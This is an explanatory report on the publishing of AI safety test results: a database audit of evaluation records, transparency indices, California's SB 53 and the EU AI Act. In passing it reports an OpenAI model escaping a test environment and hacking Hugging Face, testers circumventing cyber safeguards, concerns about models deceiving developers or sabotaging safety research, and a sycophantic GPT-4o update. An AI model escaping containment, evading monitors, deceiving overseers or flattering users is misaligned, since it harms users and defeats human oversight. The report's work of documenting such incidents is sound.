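The scores come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format for test results and a community repository that uses it. Its software converts the output of common testing tools to this format, and contributors can also add results directly. A record can include the model, the tester, the tester's relationship to the developer, the settings and the score. Descriptions of the tests come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to draft a card for each benchmark from its research paper and data pages. Two public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as their size and release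 date.

Different websites may list the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so the software has to match the names that belong together. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 of its decisions for each type of name and found it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The error rate for benchmarks is high, and such errors can merge two different tests or split one test in two, which would distort any count of how many parties had reported it.

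The database then gives every score a path with up to five levels. For a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", the path looks like this:

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that pools several benchmarks, where there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A single test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
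| Split | One part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Without the path, a reader could mistake a score on one part of one test for a score on the whole family. The same mistake could be more serious with a safety test, because many safety suites give a separate result for each type of risk, and a model with a good average can still fail badly in one category.

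For each entry, the software computes four signals, which show readers where the published information runs out.

- Reproducibility: the software flags a result if its record lacks the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, or the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, it also looks for the testing software, the test plan and the limits on the run.
- Completeness: each benchmark gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of 28 documentation fields, with fractions for partly filled ones. The completeness score is the average.
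- Provenance: the entry shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, whether anyone else did too, and which risks the benchmark involves.
- Comparability: the software raises a flag when scores for the same model and metric differ too much, either between set-ups or between reporting parties. The test is (highest score − lowest score) / (length of the scale) > 0.05.

Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks. They worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents well-documented tests as if they were good tests.

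### The audit of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results. The software updates the database daily, which may explain the difference.

Grouping results that share a model, benchmark and metric leaves 50,461 distinct combinations, of which 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%, though both are quick to record. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

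The 96.5% figure is a poor measure of how hard the tests would be to repeat in practice. A tester may have published the settings somewhere the database doesn't cover. A test whose entry has no flag may also be impossible to repeat exactly, because the check doesn't include the hardware or the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.

The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. This probably reflects gaps in the database more than gaps in the benchmarks' own documentation. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which supplies much of the documentation in the database. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%. Even a benchmark with an excellent research paper would look almost undocumented until someone generated a card for it.

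The third main finding is that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so there was no second report to check them against. That party is often someone other than the developer. For example, third parties reported 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5.

In 181 cases, more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. Some of the differences may not be real. For Llama 3.2, the database shows 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another on MMLU-Pro. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models that the software then filed under one name.

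The database has a field for a link to a preregistered test plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, so readers couldn't use the database to compare any test with its original plan. The database is young, and the empty fields don't prove that nobody preregistered a test.

### Safety and capability in the same database

Most of these figures describe AI testing in general. Reuel and colleagues sort benchmarks into 18 categories, including safety, mathematics, law and software engineering. Their three main findings pool all 18, so the 96.5% figure for missing settings is not specific to safety tests. The share for safety could be higher or lower.

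Which benchmarks count as safety tests is also a matter of judgment. A language model assigned the categories from the benchmarks' names alone, with instructions to reserve "safety" for tests of harm avoidance, toxicity or red-teaming. Human reviewers then made 17 changes, four of which added the safety label to benchmarks of hacking skill that the language model had filed only under software engineering or agents. Hacking skill is both a capability and a danger that developers test for. Hallucination and robustness have separate categories, though many people would count them as safety.

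In the audit's one figure for safety alone, developers were the only source for 0.8% of entries on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. Reuel and colleagues conclude that independent reporting is more common in safety. That may be right, but the figure could also be low because the database is missing developers' results. Developers publish many of their safety results in long model reports, and Every Eval Ever is still growing and incomplete. If contributors have added few of those reports, the database would overstate the share of safety results that come from independent testers.

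Because the database is built from published scores, it also omits any model that nobody has tested in public. SemiAnalysis's list is much cruder, but it can show that a release has no result at all.

### Scores for companies and documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 and scored 13, each on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. A company could earn up to 100 points, one for each fact it disclosed, and five of these concern risk testing:

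- the risks it considered when developing the model
- the results of risk tests that it ran before release and published at release
- the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat those tests
- the outside organisations that tested the model before release
- the parties it contracted to evaluate risks

Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to disclose risk evaluations, but often in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release. Companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average, but this total does not measure safety testing, because most of the points concern other matters, such as training data, computing power and how people use the model.

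Because each point is yes-or-no, a company that published thorough risk tests and one that published thin ones could both earn the point for risk testing. The index covered o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the same models or model families as the STREAM comparison, whose graders found large differences in detail between the three reports. Cooperation also affects the total scores, which rose by almost 10 points on average after companies saw their initial results and responded.

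The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also judges the quality of the testing. It credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests for scheming and for autonomous research ability. If correct, these judgments are more useful than a point awarded for disclosure, but they are harder for readers to check.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated almost all of the work. Their software searched the web for documentation on each of 50 models, and three language models then decided by majority vote whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total, which is cheap enough to repeat every week.

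Safety evaluation counted for 25% of the total score, and critical risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, counted for another 20%. Developers lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety. Each of these items is worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across all 50 models. Developers lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety.

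The weights partly determine which gaps look largest. Sycophancy is worth only 2 points, so even if no developer had documented it, the total loss would have been 100 points, too few to reach the top three.

Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names. This inconsistency helps explain why people and software miss information when they search such documents.

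### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Who counted | What they counted | Size of sample | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Releases | 857 | A specific safety result for that model |
| Reuel and colleagues | Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | The settings needed to repeat the test |
| Wan and colleagues | Companies, through one flagship model each | 13 | Disclosure of 100 facts, five of them on risk testing |
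| Mamirov and colleagues | Models | 50 | Public documentation, with extra weight on safety |

The AI Agent Index uses a different unit, the agent, which is a product that gives a model tools to carry out tasks. Several agents can run on the same model, but a safety test of the model doesn't cover what an agent can do with a browser or an email account.

Counts of published safety tests can all be correct and still differ widely, depending on whether they count companies, model releases, test results or agents. Suppose a developer releases a model in ten sizes and publishes one safety score, for the largest, without the test settings. It also sells an agent built on that model and publishes no tests of the agent. The share of companies with a published safety result is 100%, but the share of model releases is 10%. Outsiders could repeat 0% of the published results, and 0% of agents have a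 published test.

The definition of disclosure affects these counts just as much. About 65% of model cards in the Hugging Face sample mentioned safety evaluation, while SemiAnalysis found a result for 3.6% of releases. Mamirov and colleagues counted vague mentions, which SemiAnalysis would have rejected. The two samples also contain different models, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that Chinese developers disclose less than others.

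xAI shows how far two scores for one company can diverge. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best providers, at around 80%. In the index by Wan and colleagues, it shared last place with 14 points out of 100. The index devotes 34 points to the resources that go into building a model, such as training data and computing power, while Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their score to safety evaluation and critical risks. The two teams may also have looked at different versions of xAI's model.

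Even successive editions of one index are hard to compare. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. Some of the decline was real, since a few companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before. But the researchers had also replaced or revised all but nine of the 100 indicators, made several stricter, and added companies that had never taken part.

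## California's transparency law and the reports it requires

Developers published most of the safety results in these counts by choice. Since January 1, 2026, California has required some of them to publish a report with each new model. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It requires large companies to summarise their risk assessments but leaves the form and detail of the summary almost entirely to them.

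California's transparency law, SB 53, is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice that year. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

### What the reports must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

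Subdivision (c) of section 22757.12 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to outsiders for use, but giving it to an outside tester doesn't count.

Every frontier developer must state seven things: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns safety testing. A large frontier developer must also summarise:

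- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model

Each company writes and publishes its own framework, which must describe the company's approach to ten topics, such as setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors and securing the model against theft. The law doesn't name any test that the framework must include.

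The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. In all but the most extreme cases, this definition excludes sycophancy, which OpenAI failed to test for in April 2025, as well as bad advice to people in distress and most harms to children.

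The table sets these duties against the eight parts of scope that a reader needs to interpret a test.

| Part of scope | What a large developer must publish under subdivision (c) |
|---|---|
| System version | The release date, but not which version the testers used |
| Safeguards | Nothing on whether they were on or off during tests |
| Risks covered | A summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed, without a list of those it did not |
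| Methods | Whatever it chooses to include in the summary |
| Elicitation | Nothing specific |
| Time allowed | Nothing |
| Tester | How far third-party evaluators took part, but not their names or their ties to the company |
| Exclusions | Nothing, unless it redacts part of a document |

Because the law doesn't define "summaries", a very short report might comply. A company could write that it assessed its model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, that the model stayed below every threshold, that an outside firm ran some of the cyber tests, and that it applied its usual safeguards. The same report would score close to zero on the STREAM checklist. A court might expect more, but the text of subdivision (c) doesn't clearly require it.

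Two further clauses also leave much to companies' discretion. A developer can comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, so it can keep its existing format and doesn't have to write everything twice. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A company could therefore follow STREAM or ignore it without penalty.

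The Legislature found that some developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed. The law makes reporting mandatory for the models it covers but does little to standardise it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

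### What companies decide for themselves

A large developer has to summarise only the assessments it conducts under its framework. If the framework calls for four biological tests, the report must cover those four in some form. The company decides which tests count as formal assessments and which as experiments. If staff run a fifth test as informal research and it goes badly, the company can therefore argue that the clause does not cover it.

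The company also has considerable control over which updates need a report. The law doesn't define a "substantially modified" model, but it requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require disclosure. A developer that expected a change to be subtle, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, could probably conclude that no report was due.

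Each company posts its own reports, and no state office collects them or keeps a public list. The law doesn't specify how long a report must stay online. Anyone repeating SemiAnalysis's count for companies under California law would still have to search each company's website, and would find documents with different headings and levels of detail.

### Redactions, honest mistakes and penalties

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Unlike STREAM, the law doesn't call for an outside attestation, so nobody outside the company has to see the withheld details.

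The redaction rule also seems to apply only to material that was originally in the document. A company that blacks out part of its account of a test must explain the redaction, but it would have nothing to explain if it never mentioned the test. This gives companies a reason, perhaps unintended, to write short reports.

A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models or how the developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead the public about their compliance with their frameworks. The clause could cover some selective reporting. For example, a developer that ran several versions of a test under its framework and published only the reassuring result would find its summary of "the results" hard to defend. The clause exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere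 belief in an unreasonable claim is no defence.

Before the law can be enforced, somebody has to learn about the unpublished results. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. It argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The law's whistleblower rules help by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, who are the people most likely to know about an unpublished test. Those employees may report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

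The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the seven basic facts, but the Act sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

### What legislators took out

The Assembly committee opened its September 2025 analysis with a list of ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Several of these changes affect what the public can learn about testing.

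| Subject | Earlier version of the bill | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General could make them by regulation | The Department of Technology may recommend them to the Legislature |

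An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have put capability thresholds into the transparency reports. Developers would have had to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document their response. Under the final law, the framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, but the report on each model needs only the four summaries. A reader may have to compare the two documents to tell whether a result was good or bad, and the summary may not be precise enough for that.

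Audits were probably the greatest loss, because they could have uncovered unreported tests. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

The change on internal use affects models that companies run on their own systems, sometimes well before releasing them to the public. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the agency. They are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the agency will publish a yearly report with anonymised, pooled information on serious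 incidents, but the law doesn't provide for one on internal-use assessments. The public therefore can't see how many summaries arrive or what companies tested.

The Legislature justified the secrecy by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model got past its monitors, but a much weaker reason to withhold the date of an assessment or the general type of risk it covered.

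### Models below the 10^26 line

The duty to publish a transparency report depends on the model as well as the company. The first clear sign of how much this matters came on December 4, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

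If Kaplan counted operations the way the law does, SB 53 does not require transparency reports for those models. Anthropic may well be a large frontier developer because of other models it has trained, but subdivision (c) applies only when such a company deploys a frontier model. The system cards for the smaller models are therefore voluntary under SB 53, though European law has separate rules.

Whether the law requires a report on a model can depend on how its training operations are counted. The law adds up the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and makes two products from it, the first with another 1 × 10^25 operations and the second with another 3 × 10^25. Their totals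 are 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, so the law requires a report only on the second. The company could sell both under the same family name.

Outsiders can't easily do this calculation for real models. Transparency reports don't have to state training compute, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. A reader of a detailed system card therefore may not know whether the law required the company to publish it. If the company stopped publishing such cards, it would be equally hard to tell whether it had broken the law.

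The ban on misleading statements probably doesn't cover the smaller models either, because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. However, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, so a company that promised there to test and report on smaller models might be bound by that promise. This is uncertain, since the law only requires the framework to apply to frontier models.

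The line will become less useful as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, has a similar weakness, because both measures miss some of what later training adds. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies pace their progress by pretraining loss. Kaplan responded by comparing three OpenAI models on a capability index, IT之家 reports. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

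Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability benchmarks and outside auditors stationed at the companies. A threshold based on capability would track a model's danger more closely, but a developer can't know a model's score before training it, while it can plan its computing budget. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and only the Legislature can act on them.

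Some bills elsewhere use different thresholds. A Michigan proposal has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic set the threshold at 10^25 operations. The technology investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. This objection would be weaker against California's law, because lowering the threshold there would require a startup with revenue below $500 million to publish the seven basic facts, but not the four summaries.

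### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a first under the company's Preparedness Framework. A High model removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks.

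The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for High models. According to the group, the framework requires these safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). SB 53 obliges a large developer to comply with its own framework, so breaking a commitment in it can violate state law.

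OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company conceded in the system card that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber ability alone was enough. It promised to clarify the wording in later versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote on social media that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

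Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted in the card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, but the card gives no TerminalBench score. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

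Other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But when Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI reported that its monitoring of internal use suggested a low tendency towards misaligned behaviour. There was no threshold for long-range autonomy against which to judge these results.

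If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it met the requirement. OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring worked after the fact and would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The public therefore had no official ruling on either of the two readings of the company document.

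If the case ever reached a court, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI only in part. It covers statements, so it could excuse a reasonable but mistaken claim to have complied with the framework, but it doesn't cover the separate offence of failing to comply. Still, the critics' strongest complaint seems to be a simpler one, also made by the Midas Project, that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

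This episode also shows a weakness in a law that enforces whatever companies choose to promise. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had written a fairly specific framework and then published a long, candid system card. The card describes tests by four outside bodies, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, which found a way around the cyber safeguards after about ten hours of manual work. The law required far less detail. Critics would have had little evidence against a company with a vague framework and a one-paragraph summary, so companies may decide to disclose less.

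### The case for leaving the format open

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends the law's design. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they write detailed ones now, because AI changes so quickly, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it, while the government gets ways to check their claims.

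Three contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the question. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the California agency that receives the confidential reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before moving. The report acknowledges the law's limits, describing SB 53 as a first step and arguing that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

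The argument for flexibility is convincing for the tests themselves, because a law that had prescribed particular benchmarks in 2025 would by now require companies to run some that are too easy for their models. It is a weaker argument against a fixed list of questions, because readers will need to know which version of a model a company tested, whether the safeguards were on and what the company left out, whichever tests it used. California could have required answers to these questions without telling companies how to test their models.

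A fixed list would also serve the purpose that Singer and colleagues give for the law. Evidence from many companies is most useful to policymakers when they can compare it, which is difficult if the reports use different formats. The Reason Foundation, which favours the law's narrow scope, also thinks the law's success will depend on the value of the information in the reports.

Even the present minimum has some effect, because it binds companies that would otherwise publish little. According to Lawfare, the law formalises what developers such as Anthropic already did and compels transparency from those that had not followed best practice, such as xAI. A thin summary from such companies is better than none, though the law requires one only if their models are above the compute threshold.

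### Proposals to go further

Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If another state requires the same four summaries without specifying their contents, companies there will have the same freedom over what to disclose about their tests. A company might be able to satisfy both states with one system card, which would save effort but give readers no new information.

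Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, but ARI considers it inadequate for that purpose, mainly because nobody verifies what companies report.

OpenAI called for a stronger California law in August 2026, after one of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would make testing safer but would not by itself tell the public more about what the tests covered.

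Newsom's proposals of November 18, 2026, go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than each company, would set baseline standards, and that companies would need independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This would fill much of the gap that legislators left when they dropped audits from SB 53. These are only recommendations, and requiring the tests would not by itself make the results public.

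Newsom has also signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. The registry will list the auditors, not the tests they examine or the models they find untested.

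## The European Union's confidential model reports and public database

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document their safety tests, and an accompanying code of practice asks for more detail than California's SB 53 does. Most of this documentation goes to regulators. A separate part of the Act sets up a public database of AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and exam monitoring, but its entries will contain very little about testing.

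### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Legislators revised the rules in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke shows the changes in a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would need no transparency report in California but would fall under the EU rules. Some of the Claude models that Kaplan put below California's threshold are probably between the two thresholds.

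The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model after considering the model's benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The EU's test therefore depends less on computing power than California's does.

The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in this group, while protecting trade secrets. Readers could use the list to check whether a model is covered, which they often can't do under SB 53. The list doesn't have to include any information about how developers tested the models.

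According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers (the Act's term for developers) to address the risks of manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, cyberattacks, models escaping human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The first two make the list broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk.

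### The documentation required by Annex XI

Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Section 2 of Annex XI requires providers to document their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe in detail any fine-tuning or other adaptations, and any red-teaming by staff or outsiders.

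This is much more specific than California's requirement for "summaries". It still doesn't expressly require the company to say which version the testers used, whether safeguards were on, how long the tests lasted or which tests it dropped. A thorough description would cover these points, but a company could leave them out and argue that it had complied.

The Commission could fill these gaps without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. It could, for example, add most of the questions in the STREAM checklist, which would improve the record, though the record would still not be public.

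The provider keeps this documentation and, on request, gives it to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials must treat it as confidential. If the provider is based outside the EU, its EU representative must keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used for training, but legislators chose not to require a similar public summary of tests.

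Providers that released a model before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models in the STREAM comparison.

### The Model Report in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, which the Commission released in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign it must show this in another adequate way. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that the code's Safety and Security chapter covers the record required by Section 2 of Annex XI.

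That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds a second document, the Safety and Security Model Report. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Signatories send it to the AI Office by the time they release the model, without waiting for a request. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first sends an interim report.

The Model Report must justify the company's judgment that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include the evaluation results, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must include reports by independent evaluators where confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluator took part, it must explain why.

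Readers of public reports lack several of these items. No developer in the STREAM comparison published a sample question, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the higher danger threshold. A Model Report that follows the Code should give the AI Office at least part of that answer, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. They generally send an update for their most capable models at least every six months. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. This rule might have caught a change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but only if OpenAI had recognised in advance that the change mattered.

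Signatories agree to publish summaries of their Model Reports if and to the extent that this is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summaries need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

The condition can be read in very different ways. One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary, since outside researchers can't help assess a risk without seeing the evidence. But a company could reply that publishing a summary is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and outsiders would need to know what is in the report to challenge that judgment.

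The condition may make little difference to the largest American developers. Their system cards usually contain more than high-level descriptions of results, so they could probably point to the cards instead of publishing a separate summary. Readers would still not know how a system card differed from the confidential report on the same model.

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies outside the Code are still subject to the Act's duties if they offer their models in the EU, but they haven't agreed to the Code's condition on publishing summaries.

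### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has had three main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- Article 91 lets it request a provider's documentation, and any additional information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or through independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including source code.
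- Article 93 lets the Commission request safety measures, or require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose these fines for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for missing documentation, so it can act on selective reporting that it discovers. None of the three articles requires it to publish the answers it receives or the results of its own tests.

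The AI Office sent its first formal requests within the month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One set concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received that set.

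The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or held informal compliance talks with the AI Office. The Act requires providers to publish these summaries, so anyone can notice when one is missing. Nobody outside the AI Office could compile a similar list of companies that lack test documentation, and the Office itself may have to request the documentation to find out.

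On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents by warning that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the warning and reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU. Outsiders who wanted to compare the version a company tested with the one Europeans use therefore could not get that information from the Commission.

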